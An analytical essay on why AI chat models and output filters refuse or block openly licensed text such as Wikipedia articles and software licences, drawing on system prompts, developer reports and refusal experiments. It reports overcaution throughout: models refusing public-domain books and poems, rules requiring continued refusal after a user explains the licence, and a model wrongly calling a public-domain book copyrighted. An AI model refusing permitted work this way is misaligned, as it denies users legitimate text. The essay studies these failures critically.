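Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it to respond to requests in the way they want. In the second stage, they show it examples of good replies, or have people and other models score its replies, and adjust its parameters to make good replies more likely. A model trained on many examples of refusing to provide song lyrics becomes more likely to refuse requests for them.

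This kind of training makes refusal more likely across a range of similar requests, rather than storing a rule with a list of exceptions. "Give me the full text of the Wikipedia article on X" looks much like the same request for a newspaper article. The main legal difference is the licence, which users rarely mention.

Companies also write down the behaviour they are aiming for, in documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Such a document can guide the people who prepare the training examples, and a company can also train the model on it directly. In late 2025 a user found that Claude 4.5 Opus would recite long passages about its character. According to Willison (2025), the user generated the text ten times and found almost no variation, which would be surprising if the model were inventing it. Amanda Askell of Anthropic then confirmed that the passages came from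 a real document.

The model processes a system prompt together with the user's message as one text. Changing the prompt doesn't require retraining, so it's a quick way to correct a habit left by training. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, uses the term "hot fix" for one such correction, an instruction for Claude to avoid the word "honestly". Breunig suspects that Anthropic either found the habit hard to train away or noticed it too late.

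System prompts change how often a model refuses. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5, the safety instructions in its chat product's system prompt made the model handle harmful requests better than it did without a system prompt. Anthropic found a similar improvement for Fable 5.1. Those tests concerned harmful requests, so they don't show how much a copyright instruction changes how a model answers a request for an encyclopedia article.

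A model can also refuse when the system prompt gives it no reason to. GPT-4 Turbo's refusals over the public court hearing probably came from training. They continued even when the prompt stated that no copyright applied.

### Which instructions the public can read

Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, describes Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products. Someone who gets a copyright refusal from ChatGPT or Gemini therefore has no official prompt to check.

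According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's published prompts apply only to its website and mobile apps, not to the API that other developers use to build products on Claude. Those developers write their own system prompts, so two products that use the same model can treat a Wikipedia request differently.

The published prompts are also incomplete. *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) compares an official prompt with a copy extracted from the model. The official version leaves out the instructions for Claude's tools. The search tool's instructions alone take up 6,471 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and include the copyright rules.

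The same gap seems to exist in newer versions. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, asked Fable 5.1 about a feature that its published prompt doesn't mention. According to its reply, extra blocks of instructions follow the main prompt, depending on which tools the user has switched on, and some of these cover web search and citation. A model's account of its own instructions isn't reliable evidence by itself, but this one matches the extracted copies.

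Anthropic can also add instructions partway through a conversation. The official prompts for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 list several reminders that Claude may receive when a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, flags something. One is called "ip_reminder", where "ip" presumably stands for intellectual property. The prompts don't include its wording, so a user could get a refusal that no published rule explains.

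Extracted copies fill some of these gaps, but they are unofficial and may be out of date or incomplete. A model asked to recite its prompt can also invent parts of it.

### Anthropic's copyright rules from 2025 to 2026

The May 2025 search rules, which Willison quotes from the unofficial copy, allowed Claude one quotation per response, shorter than 15 words and in quotation marks with a citation. They also barred summaries of 30 words or more that might replace the original. The rules applied "regardless of what the user says" and had no exception for openly licensed text, so Claude could have quoted only up to 14 words per response from a Wikipedia article it fetched with its search tool.

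Copyright law has no 15-word threshold, so a shorter quotation can sometimes infringe and a much longer one is often fair use. Anthropic set the limit as a safety margin, without regard to who wrote the text or how it is licensed.

The official part of the same prompt was more generous, telling Claude to assume that an ambiguous request was for something legal. It also told Claude not to explain its refusals, because explanations come across as "preachy and annoying". The unofficial search rules told Claude not to mention copyright needlessly. A user might therefore have received a short summary instead of an article without learning that a copyright rule was the reason.

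The rules had become stricter by November 2025, according to *Claude 4.5 Opus System Prompt* (2025), another unofficial copy. Under its search instructions, quoting 15 or more words from one source is a "severe violation", and Claude may quote each source only once. Copyright takes precedence over users' requests and helpfulness, and only safety ranks higher.

When a user asks for a passage from an article or book, this copy also requires Claude to decline "regardless of how they phrase the request" and offer a summary of two or three sentences. Claude may not get around the limit with a close paraphrase or follow the original's structure point by point. In one example, a user asks Claude to find an article about fisheries and read out two paragraphs on ocean warming. The sample answer quotes four words, "70 kilometers per decade", and refers the user to the link for the rest.

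The copy's reasons for this are that copyright violations harm creators and publishers and could expose users to legal risk. Both are sound for a newspaper article but weak for openly licensed text.

A new copyright paragraph appeared in an official Claude prompt on 1 September 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026) gives the text in English, although the page's title is in Korean. The paragraph is in the main prompt, not the search instructions, so it applies whether or not Claude has searched the web.

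The new paragraph bars Claude from printing all or any part of a song's lyrics or a poem, and it also covers "passages from books and articles". Much of the wording seems meant to block particular tricks. It covers the last lines of a song, a melody written out note by note, and lyrics that a user pastes in one line at a time while claiming to have written them. Willison reads system prompts as lists of things a model did before its developers told it not to. He doubts the timing of this addition was a coincidence, because two music publishers had just sued Anthropic.

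The table compares these rules with two official prompts for Claude Opus 5, a model in the same app. Anthropic published the earlier prompt in *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) and the later one in *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026).

| Date | Model | Status of the text | Rule on reproducing an article |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude 4 | Unofficial copy | One quotation of under 15 words per response |
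| November 2025 | Claude 4.5 Opus | Unofficial copy | One quotation of under 15 words per source; decline requests for passages |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Official | No copyright rule in the section on refusals |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Official | No passages, in whole or in part |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Official | No copyright rule in the section on refusals |

None of these texts makes an exception for openly licensed text. The September wording may not apply to the newer model that Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes, since Anthropic revises its prompts between versions.

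### The Wikipedia request under the Fable 5.1 rule

Suppose a user asks Fable 5.1 for the full text of the Wikipedia article on Hurricane Walaka. The rule begins with the type of work, and the user has called this one an article, which is enough for a refusal if the rule is taken literally. Asking for only the opening paragraph wouldn't help, because the rule also covers parts of a work.

The rule also has no exception for old prose, although it allows lyrics and poems first published before 1929. Read literally, it would stop Claude from printing a page of *Pride and Prejudice*, published in 1813. Anthropic probably didn't intend that, since a later paragraph about drawings allows public-domain works in general.

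The user might then point out that Wikipedia's licence permits copying. The rule doesn't cover statements about licences, but it does require Claude to rely on its own knowledge of a work's date "rather than the person's say-so", and to decline when it is unsure. A model could easily apply the same standard to claims about permission. But it wouldn't need to take the user's word, because Wikipedia's licence is well known and appears on every article page.

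Once Claude has declined a request, the rule requires it to keep declining "narrower or reworded versions" for the rest of the conversation. This makes sense when someone is trying to extract a song line by line, but it also applies when a user responds to a mistaken refusal by explaining the licence or asking for a shorter extract. That user may have more success starting a new conversation than arguing.

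Under this rule, Claude also offers "to describe or analyze the work instead", which in practice usually means a summary of the article. Claude is also instructed, for reasons unrelated to copyright, to keep its responses brief and to give a high-level summary when a user asks for an explanation. A short answer to a request for a long article may therefore come from an instruction about style.

Claude may also refuse to reproduce text that the user pasted in. The example of a song that a user pastes in line by line shows that Claude can count text as reproduced even when the user supplied it. Someone who pastes in a Wikipedia article and asks for a tidier layout is asking Claude to repeat the article's passages. It is less clear whether the rule covers translation, because it forbids reproducing a work and doesn't mention translating one.

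### Whether "articles" includes encyclopedia entries

The ordinary meaning of "article" supports the literal reading. Wikipedia calls its own pages articles, and so does nearly everyone who asks for one. The rule doesn't limit the word to newspapers, magazines or paid publications. Its author made an exception for old lyrics and poems but not for Wikipedia, and that omission may well have been deliberate.

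The rule's purpose supports a narrower reading. Exempting old songs and poems makes sense only if the rule is meant to prevent copying that is restricted by copyright, and copyright doesn't stop anyone from copying a Wikipedia article with credit. The paragraph on drawings also allows a person's own artwork, which is usually under copyright but comes from someone who can give permission. A model that followed the rule's purpose would supply the article and name the licence.

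The narrower reading fits the rule's purpose better, but the literal one is easier to apply, because a model that follows its instructions closely can reach it without considering that purpose. Breunig suspects that newer Claude models follow instructions more literally, which might explain why detailed prompts that worked with older models sometimes give worse results with Fable. If so, a badly drafted rule would do more damage in a newer model.

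The wording supports both readings, so Fable 5.1 might print an article in one conversation and refuse to in another, much as GPT-4.1 did when Dai and colleagues repeated their requests.

### The 1929 date

The rule's cutoff, "before 1929", was already out of date when Anthropic published it. United States copyright in works of this age lasts until the end of the 95th year after publication, so works from 1928 entered the public domain on 1 January 2024, and the rule's cutoff was correct only during that year. The legal cutoff moves forward a year every January, and by September 2026 works published before 1931 were in the public domain.

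The rule thus withholds two years of songs and poems that anyone in the United States may copy, including "Singin' in the Rain", published in 1929. This is most likely because someone remembered an older figure. A rule that referred to the current public-domain cutoff would stay correct, but Claude would have to work out the year each time.

The date is also wrong for other countries, many of which protect a work until 70 years after the author's death. T. S. Eliot published *The Waste Land* in 1922 and died in 1965, so the poem is in the public domain in the United States but under copyright in the United Kingdom until the end of 2035. The rule would let Claude recite it to a reader in London. Like any rule based on a single date, it blocks some lawful copying and allows some that may be unlawful.

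No date test could help with text as recent as Wikipedia's.

### Broader principles that favour helping

The Opus 5 prompts include an instruction, absent from the Fable 5.1 prompt, that Claude "defaults to helping" and declines only when helping would create "a concrete, specific risk of serious harm". Reproducing a Wikipedia article with credit creates no such risk. Based on the published text alone, users of the same app should get the article if they select Opus 5 but may not if they select Fable 5.1.

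The unpublished instructions could narrow that difference. If Opus 5 has search rules like those in the 2025 copies, it may refuse to print an article it has just fetched, even though its main prompt favours helping. Training could also make it refuse. But the difference shows that Anthropic didn't think every model's main prompt needed a written ban on reproducing passages.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, is closer in spirit to the Opus 5 instruction. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to care about creators' rights and not to help anyone infringe them, but also recognises that most uses of existing works are legitimate, giving analysis, brief quotation and parody as examples. A ban on reproducing any part of a book or article is stricter, because it leaves little room for brief quotation.

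Under the constitution, refusing a reasonable request because of an unlikely harm also counts as a failure, and an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe. Applied to Wikipedia, these principles favour supplying the text, since reproducing it with credit infringes nobody's rights. But the principles are general, while the system prompt is specific and part of the model's immediate input. When the two conflict, a model will often follow the more specific instruction.

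OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar rule. The first version, from May 2024, instructed models to respect creators and their intellectual property rights while still trying to be helpful, and OpenAI kept the rule when it expanded the document in February 2025. In the 2024 version's examples, a model asked for the lyrics of a copyrighted song should decline to give them in full and offer a summary or analysis, but it should provide the first stanza of "The Old Vicarage, Grantchester", which Rupert Brooke wrote in 1912, if a user asks for it.

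A Wikipedia article falls between those examples because it is under copyright, like the song, but anyone may reproduce it, as with the poem. A model would refuse if it followed the song example and comply if it followed the poem example. An example with an openly licensed text would have resolved this ambiguity, and OpenAI could also have used it to show how the model should give credit.

### Arguments for and against a fixed rule

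Critics of the Fable 5.1 wording say it is excessive. It bars quoting even a single line of a song, which hinders ordinary conversations about music and literature, because people often quote the works they discuss. They also find it inconsistent with the abilities that AI companies advertise. Someone who trusts a model to analyse a contract might expect it to distinguish a newspaper story from a freely licensed encyclopedia.

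Anthropic has been moving away from fixed rules elsewhere. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, about the company's coding tool, quotes Tariq Shihipar of Anthropic's technical staff as saying that the newest models work better with a smaller prompt, and that Anthropic now tries to steer them through context rather than prohibitions. Breunig found a similar change in Fable 5.1's search instructions. The previous version told Claude how many searches to run for each kind of question, and the new one tells it to use as many as it needs "and no more".

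Anthropic thus gave Claude more freedom over searching at about the same time as it wrote a stricter rule on copyright. This may be because an unnecessary search wastes only a few seconds, while reproduced song lyrics can become evidence in a lawsuit.

The first argument for a fixed rule is that the legal judgement is hard. Fair use depends on circumstances that the model usually knows little about, and users can lie, for example by claiming to have written a song. A model that weighed each case would wrongly refuse some requests and wrongly grant others, and it might give different answers to the same request. Anthropic's staff can also test whether Claude obeys a fixed rule, and its lawyers can show a court exactly what the company told the model to do.

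This is a good reason not to let a model decide fair use for itself, but a much weaker reason to refuse Wikipedia text, because the licence applies whatever the user's purpose and doesn't require that judgement. Anthropic could keep a fixed rule and add a sentence allowing Claude to reproduce openly licensed text if it names the source and the licence. That would be no harder to apply than the exception for old poems, which already requires Claude to know when a work was first published.

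Users could abuse such an exception by claiming that a paywalled story came from Wikipedia. Anthropic could guard against this as it already does for dates, by telling Claude to rely on what it knows or the page it has fetched rather than on the user's claim. Some cases would still be doubtful, especially when Claude writes from memory, but a request for a named Wikipedia article usually wouldn't be.

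## How output filters stop text that matches existing documents

An output filter can stop an answer even when the model's instructions allow it to print a Wikipedia article. The filter can also catch copying that the instructions failed to prevent. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows why a company might want this second check. The researchers gave a model the openings of news articles and compared its continuations with the originals. On one set of articles, the longest overlap was 542 characters both with and without a copyright instruction in the system prompt.

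### How matching works

To build a filter, developers choose the texts it should catch, cut them into short overlapping sequences of words or characters, and store the sequences in an index. The filter cuts the model's output in the same way and looks up each sequence. If neighbouring sequences are in the index, it joins them into one longer match. When a match reaches a set length, the filter stops the output.

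Suppose the index contains this invented encyclopedia sentence: "The keeper lit the lamp every evening until the harbour closed in 1931." A model then writes, "Locals say the keeper lit the lamp every evening until the war began." The filter uses four-word sequences, ignores capitalisation, and stops any match of eight words or more.

The model's 13-word sentence contains ten overlapping four-word sequences. Six consecutive ones are in the index, from "the keeper lit the" to "every evening until the". The other four contain "say" or "war", which the indexed sentence doesn't. When k consecutive sequences of n words match, they cover n + k − 1 words, so this match is 4 + 6 − 1 = 9 words long. That is over the limit, so the filter stops the answer. With a limit of 12 words, the filter would have let the sentence through.

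If a filter runs while the model is still writing, the user would see the sentence break off at "until", where the match reaches eight words.

Zhang and colleagues' own system, BloomScrub, checks sequences of 25 characters and ignores differences in spacing, punctuation and capitals. A match of 100 characters therefore takes 76 consecutive hits. A model rewrites the matching passages, and the system checks the result again. If a long match remains after several attempts, the system can replace the whole answer with a one-line apology. Neither outcome helps someone who wants the exact wording of a Wikipedia article.

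A low limit on match length blocks phrases that nobody could reasonably avoid, such as the 41-character name "Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change", while a high limit lets more copying through. No limit can separate a complete Wikipedia article from a complete newspaper article, because both would produce very long matches.

An index for a commercial product may have to cover millions of documents. BloomScrub keeps its index small with a Bloom filter, a data structure that *Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023) also uses. The Bloom filter converts each sequence into a hash, a short numerical fingerprint, and stores only the hashes. A lookup sometimes reports a sequence that isn't in the index, but it never misses one that is. These false matches matter little when an output filter needs dozens of matches in a row to stop text. If such a filter wrongly stops a long passage, the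 match is probably real but the copying is lawful.

A basic Bloom filter also doesn't record which document a sequence came from, so it can't be used to check that document's licence. Developers who wanted to allow openly licensed text would have to leave it out when building the filter.

### Why filters misjudge open text

A match shows that two texts are similar. Whether someone may copy the text depends on who owns it and what the owner permits, and the filter can't determine either from the words. In the lighthouse example, the match is nine words long whether the indexed sentence comes from a paywalled magazine or from Wikipedia.

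A filter can block Wikipedia text even if Wikipedia is left out of its index. Wikipedia's licence lets anyone republish the articles, so the same sentences appear on mirror sites, in blog posts and in news stories, sometimes without credit. If the index includes one of those pages, the original article will match it, because the filter compares wording and doesn't identify which text is the copy. The copied page may carry an "all rights reserved" notice, which would cause a filter that checked for permission to block the text wrongly.

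Frequent copying also makes exact reproduction more likely, because models tend to memorise passages that appear many times in their training text. By permitting copies, an open licence can make a model more likely to reproduce a text and can also make that text harder to keep out of an index.

### Google's RECITATION code

When Google's filter stops Gemini, developers receive the code RECITATION. This is the code that Halas got when translating pages from their own website.

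Google's descriptions of the code vary. Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse*, a reference page for developers, says the content "may be a recitation from a source". Google's *Troubleshooting guide* says the output "may resemble certain data". Google Cloud's *FinishReason*, which documents an older version of the software, uses the phrase "flagged for unauthorized citations", and Google's *API errors* gives the explanation "Copyright or recitation restrictions blocked the request".

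None of these descriptions mentions a check for permission, though the word "unauthorized" might suggest one. Google also doesn't explain in them how long a match must be or which texts it compares the output with. A reply to Martin_Phee on Google's developer forum refers to copyrighted sources in the model's training data.

When a response from Google's software includes citations, each one can list the source's address, title, publication date and licence. A developer could use this to see that a passage came from an openly licensed page, but the filter may not consider the licence before it stops the output.

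Developers' reports suggest that permission makes little or no difference to these filters. In *Encountering the finishReason*, a team describes using Gemini to extract text from documents the team had full legal permission to use. They said so in the prompt, but the filter kept stopping the output, and some responses came with a link to the same text on the open web.

An output filter can match text to the wrong source. The developer Martin_Phee had processed about 24,000 PDFs before Gemini began blocking documents from the US Food and Drug Administration's website. The source Gemini listed was a patent application that the developer wasn't using. Drug companies often describe the same product to the patent office and to the regulator, which may be why the wording matched.

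Text from private documents can also trigger the filter. *finishReason*, a 2026 forum post by Daniel, describes a legal assistant built on a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. Its users upload their own contracts, leases and court reports for analysis, and Gemini increasingly stopped partway through its answers. In one case, the filter stopped Gemini after only 347 tokens of output, on a prompt of about 255,000 tokens, with a message that the answer "may contain material that resembles existing copyrighted works". Lawyers reuse standard clauses, so a private lease may share whole paragraphs with leases already online.

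Output filters are especially awkward for transcription because accurate transcripts of the same recording have to match. In *Recitation Error Issue w/ Audio*, a developer reports repeated stops on one publicly available recording and suspects that a transcript was already online. Another participant had the same problem with a university's recording of "Arthur the Rat". Dialect researchers ask people to read this story aloud to compare accents, so correct transcripts of different readings are much the same.

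Most of these developers seem to have had trouble because their output matched text that was already online. A Wikipedia article is also already online, though none of them was trying to reproduce one.

### Anthropic's content filtering message

Anthropic's filter produces the error "Output blocked by content filtering policy". The model doesn't write this message, and the message doesn't include the reason for the block.

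Anthropic explains in *Why am I receiving an 'Output blocked by content filtering policy' error?* that output blocks generally come from its efforts to stop people from using Claude to "replicate or regurgitate pre-existing materials". Its reason is that Claude's purpose is to create new content, not to reproduce existing material. It says that its terms forbid infringing uses and that it may suspend people who repeatedly try to extract copyrighted text. It also acknowledges that the error sometimes appears when users don't intend to replicate anything.

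"Pre-existing materials" is a much broader category than unlawfully copied ones. It includes *Pride and Prejudice*, the US Constitution and every Wikipedia article. If the filter works as Anthropic describes, it may block a Wikipedia article just because the text already existed, without any mistake about the licence.

In its explanation, Anthropic doesn't say how long a match must be to trigger the filter, which texts are in its index, or whether it checks for a licence. Court records add little. *Order on Fair Use* (2025), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in a lawsuit by book authors, confirms that software filtered both users' prompts and Claude's responses. The judge noted that neither side had raised the question of copies used for the filtering software, so the order doesn't settle whether Anthropic compares Claude's output with stored copies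 of books.

In a separate case, the same court approved a partial agreement between Anthropic and a group of music publishers, the *Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025). Anthropic promised to keep its existing "Guardrails" and to apply similar ones "on text input and output" in new models. The agreement describes these only as measures that Anthropic says are meant to prevent infringing output. They probably include the filter behind the error message, though the agreement doesn't mention it.

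Microsoft has been more open about a filter it offers to other companies. Its page *Protected material* lists limits of 200 characters for a passage from a news article and 11 words for song lyrics, but allows news and lyrics in the public domain. The filter also covers recipes and "selected web content", meaning only pages from the medical site WebMD. A Wikipedia article should therefore usually pass, unless it shares a long passage with a text in one of those categories.

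Microsoft's rules still make no exception for openly licensed news text. They allow news text if its copyright has expired, if the owner has given up the copyright, or if the text was never copyrighted. A news article under a Creative Commons licence meets none of these conditions, because its author permits copying but keeps the copyright.

### The blocked software licences

The most detailed reports about Anthropic's filter concern the standard licences that programmers add to their projects. These licences are a useful comparison with Wikipedia because their publishers generally want people to copy them word for word. The Free Software Foundation, for example, lets anyone distribute exact copies of the GNU General Public License (GPL) but doesn't allow changes to its text. If a model rewrote the GPL to avoid a match, programmers couldn't use the result as the GPL.

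In *Claude Code fails to fetch or create the GPL v3.0 license* (September 2025), mccoyb described asking Anthropic's coding tool to add the GPL to a project. The tool first tried to download the text, but the server rejected the request. When Claude then began writing out the licence, the filter stopped it.

A similar report followed in early 2026 on the forum of Cursor, a code editor that offers Claude. The user who started the thread, *How to turn this off?*, posted the file that had triggered the error, an 11.1 KB licence. They didn't name the licence, but the standard text of Apache 2.0 is about that size. They had noticed that the blocks came when Claude was writing out text that would have been more sensible to copy from a file. Cursor's staff confirmed that the error came directly from Anthropic.

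By May 2026, freedomben had seen the same error on three projects while trying to add the AGPL, a version of the GPL that also covers software people use over a network.

A June 2026 test of 13 licences received more attention, mostly through automated news sites. PulseAugur's *Anthropic's Claude AI Blocks Copyleft Software Licenses* links to the original post, "Anthropic Hard-Blocks Certain Copyleft Licenses", by the user Consistent-Aspect979 on Reddit's Anthropic forum. Copyleft is the software term for a condition like ShareAlike.

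The results come second-hand from *Anthropic Blocks Claude from Outputting GPL, Apache, 7 Other Licenses*, an AI-generated article on gentic.news. The headline implies nine blocked licences, but the article lists eight. According to the list, the user asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the exact text of each licence, and the model output five of them. The table adds each licence's type and approximate length.

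| Licence | Type | Approximate length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTFPL | Permissive | Under 100 words | Reproduced |
| MIT, BSD-2, BSD-3 | Permissive | 150 to 250 words | Reproduced |
| Unlicense | Public-domain dedication | 200 words | Reproduced |
| BSL | Restricts commercial use, not copyleft | Several hundred words | Blocked |
| Apache 2.0 | Permissive | 1,600 words | Blocked |
| MPL-2.0, EPL-2.0 | Copyleft | 2,000 to 2,500 words | Blocked |
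| LGPL-2.1, GPL-3, AGPL-3, SSPL | Copyleft | Over 4,000 words | Blocked |

The GPL, the AGPL and Apache 2.0 all allow commercial use, so the pattern can't be due to Anthropic blocking licences that prevent it, as the Reddit user suspected. The copyleft explanation fits better, since Claude reproduced none of the copyleft licences on the list. But Claude didn't reproduce Apache 2.0 either, which the article wrongly counts as copyleft. Apache 2.0 is permissive, so people may release their changed versions under other terms. The BSL, which the article describes as a restriction on cloud companies, isn't copyleft either.

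All 13 results are consistent with a length limit. Every licence that came through has fewer than about 250 words, and every blocked one is longer. This suggests a filter that stops long matches whatever the text says about reuse, though it is an inference from one user's test and Anthropic hasn't confirmed it. If it is right, the limit must be far higher than Microsoft's 200 characters, because the MIT licence came through with about 1,000. Most Wikipedia articles on well-known subjects are longer than the shortest licence that failed.

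Some of the results may not come from the filter. The article quotes Claude as replying, "I'm not able to reproduce the full license text verbatim." That is a refusal by the model, not the filter's error message, and the model's training or system prompt could have caused it. Anthropic might also have exempted a few common short licences by hand. A better test would include short copyleft licences and more long permissive ones, and would count refusals separately from filter errors.

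Two other explanations are weaker. gentic.news suggests that printing a copyleft licence could bind Anthropic to its terms. But a licence sets conditions for using work released under it, and printing its text doesn't place Claude or anything else under those conditions. In the discussion of mccoyb's report, a commenter wondered whether Anthropic wanted to stop Claude from accidentally relicensing a customer's code. Such a safeguard would also have to block the MIT licence, because that licence would let anyone reuse a company's private code. Another commenter there said that Claude Code had once tried to add the MIT licence to a proprietary project.

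If length is the cause, the filter would probably also stop the GFDL, whose full text has to accompany anything copied under it.

### GitHub Copilot's code matching

In June 2022, the code-hosting site GitHub gave users of its coding assistant, Copilot, an option to block any suggestion that matched 150 or more characters of public code, ignoring spaces. By November, GitHub had concluded that blocking "doesn't address all use cases" (*Preview*, 2022) and was planning to show developers where the matching code appeared.

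That feature arrived the following year. *Introducing code referencing for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2023) describes how Copilot compares a suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in total, with an index of public code on GitHub. The check must finish within 10 to 20 milliseconds. Developers can choose to block matches or to see them with a list of the projects containing the same code and their licences. With the list, they can give credit, follow the licence or reject the suggestion.

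Unlike a basic Bloom filter, this index links each match to particular files. But GitHub refreshes it only every few months, so it can miss new code and list files that no longer exist. It also doesn't cover private projects or code on other sites.

Matches occur in fewer than 1% of Copilot's suggestions, mostly when a developer starts with an empty or nearly empty file. With little surrounding code to adapt to, Copilot is more likely to produce something common. A request for a Wikipedia article from memory is similar, since the model has little more than a title to work from.

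When GitHub examined the matches, it found that the same code often appeared in dozens or hundreds of projects, under several licences that sometimes conflicted. Its instructions for viewing matches give the example of FizzBuzz, a counting exercise that many beginners write. One suggestion matches two files, one under the GPL and one with no licence that GitHub could identify. Copilot can't determine which of them, if either, is the source. Blocking the suggestion because of the second file would disregard the permission the GPL gives, while relying on the GPL might credit someone who had copied the code.

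GitHub leaves that decision to the developer. The decision would often be easier for a Wikipedia article, because the user has already named the source and the article's public history shows when each sentence first appeared there.

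## What experiments show about refusal and reproduction

Developers' complaints and one user's test of 13 software licences show that models and filters sometimes block text that anyone may copy, but not how often. Controlled experiments can measure how often this happens, but researchers designed most of them to detect models that reproduce too much protected text, so the results need careful interpretation when used to judge whether models reproduce too little.

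### Why a low score is hard to interpret

A model may reproduce almost nothing from a novel because it refuses to copy a work under copyright, because it hasn't memorized the novel well enough to recite it, or because it refuses every request for a long quotation, even from books that anyone may copy. If researchers measure only how much of the output matches the original, the score is low in all three cases.

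Counting refusals shows whether a model fails to reproduce a text because it refuses or because it hasn't memorized the text. Testing both public-domain and copyrighted books shows whether the refusals depend on copyright.

Both measures still fail on some replies. Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Know to Respect Copyright Notice?*, describe a model that was supposed to repeat a passage but instead asked whether the passage came from a particular novel. The overlap was low, although the model hadn't refused. Another reply began by declining to repeat text that might be under copyright, offered an original story instead, and then reproduced most of the passage. A search for refusal phrases would count that reply as a refusal, while an overlap score would count it as a copy.

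### Refusals of public-domain poems and books

*SHIELD* used five collections of text. The 100 popular books and 100 well-known English poems were free to copy in most countries, while the 50 bestsellers and the lyrics of 100 songs were under copyright. The fifth collection contained 20 books that are protected in some countries but not in others.

The researchers requested each text by title, asking for the first 100 words of a book or the whole of a poem or song. They also gave the model the first 50 words with no instruction, to see whether it would continue. They counted replies that contained a stock refusal phrase and measured how much the output overlapped with the original. One of their overlap measures, ROUGE-L, runs from 0 to 1 and rises as more of the original's words appear in the output in the same order.

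The table gives the results for the free texts, averaged over both kinds of prompt.

| Model | Poems refused | Books refused | Overlap with poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 81.0% | 75.0% | 0.132 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.5% | 17.0% | 0.414 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.5% | 3.5% | 0.425 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.5% | 3.5% | 0.722 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.675 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.0% | 3.5% | 0.181 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 4.0% | 0.218 |
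| Mistral 7B | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.172 |

Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral 7B had similarly low overlap with the poems. Claude's was low because it refused four times out of five. Mistral almost never refused, so the researchers concluded that it probably hadn't memorised the texts.

Claude refused 75% of requests for protected books, the same rate as for free books, so copyright status seems to have made no difference. Gemini 1.5 Pro got it backwards, refusing 17% of requests for free books and none for protected ones. GPT-4o distinguished between the two much better, refusing 2% of requests for free books and 49% for protected ones.

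In one example, Claude declined to give the first 1,000 words of *A Tale of Two Cities*, which Dickens published in 1859, because that would copy "copyrighted material".

The 20 books with mixed status are the closest examples in the study to text with a complicated legal position. When the researchers requested them by title, GPT-4o refused 80% of the time and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo only 5%. GPT-4o seems to have treated books of doubtful status much like protected ones, and it might do the same with Wikipedia articles.

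These models are now old, so their rates can't be applied to current ones. The study still shows how much models of the same period differed.

### What models produced instead

A model that doesn't reproduce the requested text may produce something other than a refusal. For *LLMs and Memorization*, Mueller, Görge and colleagues (2024) read samples of output by hand to see what models produced instead. They tested seven models, in the versions available by mid-January 2024, on 20 copyrighted and 20 public-domain books. Their 1,147 prompts included requests for a full first chapter, for the passage that introduces a character, and for the continuation of a famous first sentence.

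The researchers counted a match as significant if it was longer than 160 characters, roughly two lines of print. The number comes from a German law on content that users upload to online platforms, which presumes under certain conditions that copying up to 160 characters of a text is lawful. Copying more is not necessarily unlawful, but the researchers presumed it was for their experiment. The threshold has no legal relevance to openly licensed text.

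The matching method tolerated isolated one-word differences, such as British versus American spellings, and found 52.5% more matches than exact comparison did. Tolerating these differences makes sense for copyright, since changing one word rarely makes a copy lawful. It is less suitable for checking accuracy, because one missing "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

For each group of books, the researchers added up the significant matches from all the prompts and divided by the number of books. They then compared the two groups:

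discrimination ratio = characters per protected book ÷ characters per public-domain book

A low ratio means that the model reproduced much less of the protected books than of the free ones. GPT-4 (775 ÷ 33,034) and GPT-3.5 (62 ÷ 2,716) both scored 0.023, so by this measure they were equally good at telling protected books from free ones. But GPT-4 supplied 12 times as much free text, which shows that a model can have a low ratio and still refuse to reproduce a great deal of text that is free to use.

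The hand-labelled samples show where the free text went. These are the responses to requests for public-domain books from three of the models:

| Response | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match of more than 160 characters | 59.1% | 4.7% | 17.8% |
| Shorter match | 11.9% | 2.2% | 18.1% |
| Refusal that cites copyright | 17.6% | 34.8% | 10.3% |
| Other refusal | 1.4% | 56.3% | 1.2% |
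| Invented text | 4.8% | 0.7% | 39.0% |
| Summary or similar | 4.3% | 1.4% | 7.6% |
| Unrelated answer | 0.9% | 0.0% | 6.0% |

GPT-3.5 refused 91% of these requests and 96% of requests for protected books. GPT-4 refused 19% and 74%, respectively. Llama 2 presented text it had made up as the book's in 39% of its answers.

Mueller and colleagues also saw GPT-4 claim that a public-domain book was under copyright, even after correctly giving the publication date it needed to work out the book's status. A model could similarly describe Wikipedia's licence correctly and still refuse to reproduce its text.

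OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 during 2023, and the researchers compared the June and November versions. GPT-3.5's output of protected text fell from 2,895 characters per book to 62, but its output of free text also fell, from 25,390 to 2,716. GPT-4 produced less protected text, down from 3,324 to 775, and more free text, up from 23,199 to 33,034. So a company can reduce copying of protected books without withholding free ones, though perhaps not by as much, since the November version of GPT-4 still produced over 12 times as much protected text as that of GPT-3.5.

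### Text supplied by the user

When the text is already in the conversation, poor memory can't explain a failure to repeat it. In 2024, Xu, Li and colleagues gave six models passages of 100 to 1,000 words from books, film scripts, news articles and software documentation, and asked them to repeat, paraphrase or translate the passage, or extract a sentence from it. Some passages carried their original copyright notice, some the words "All Rights Reserved", and some no notice.

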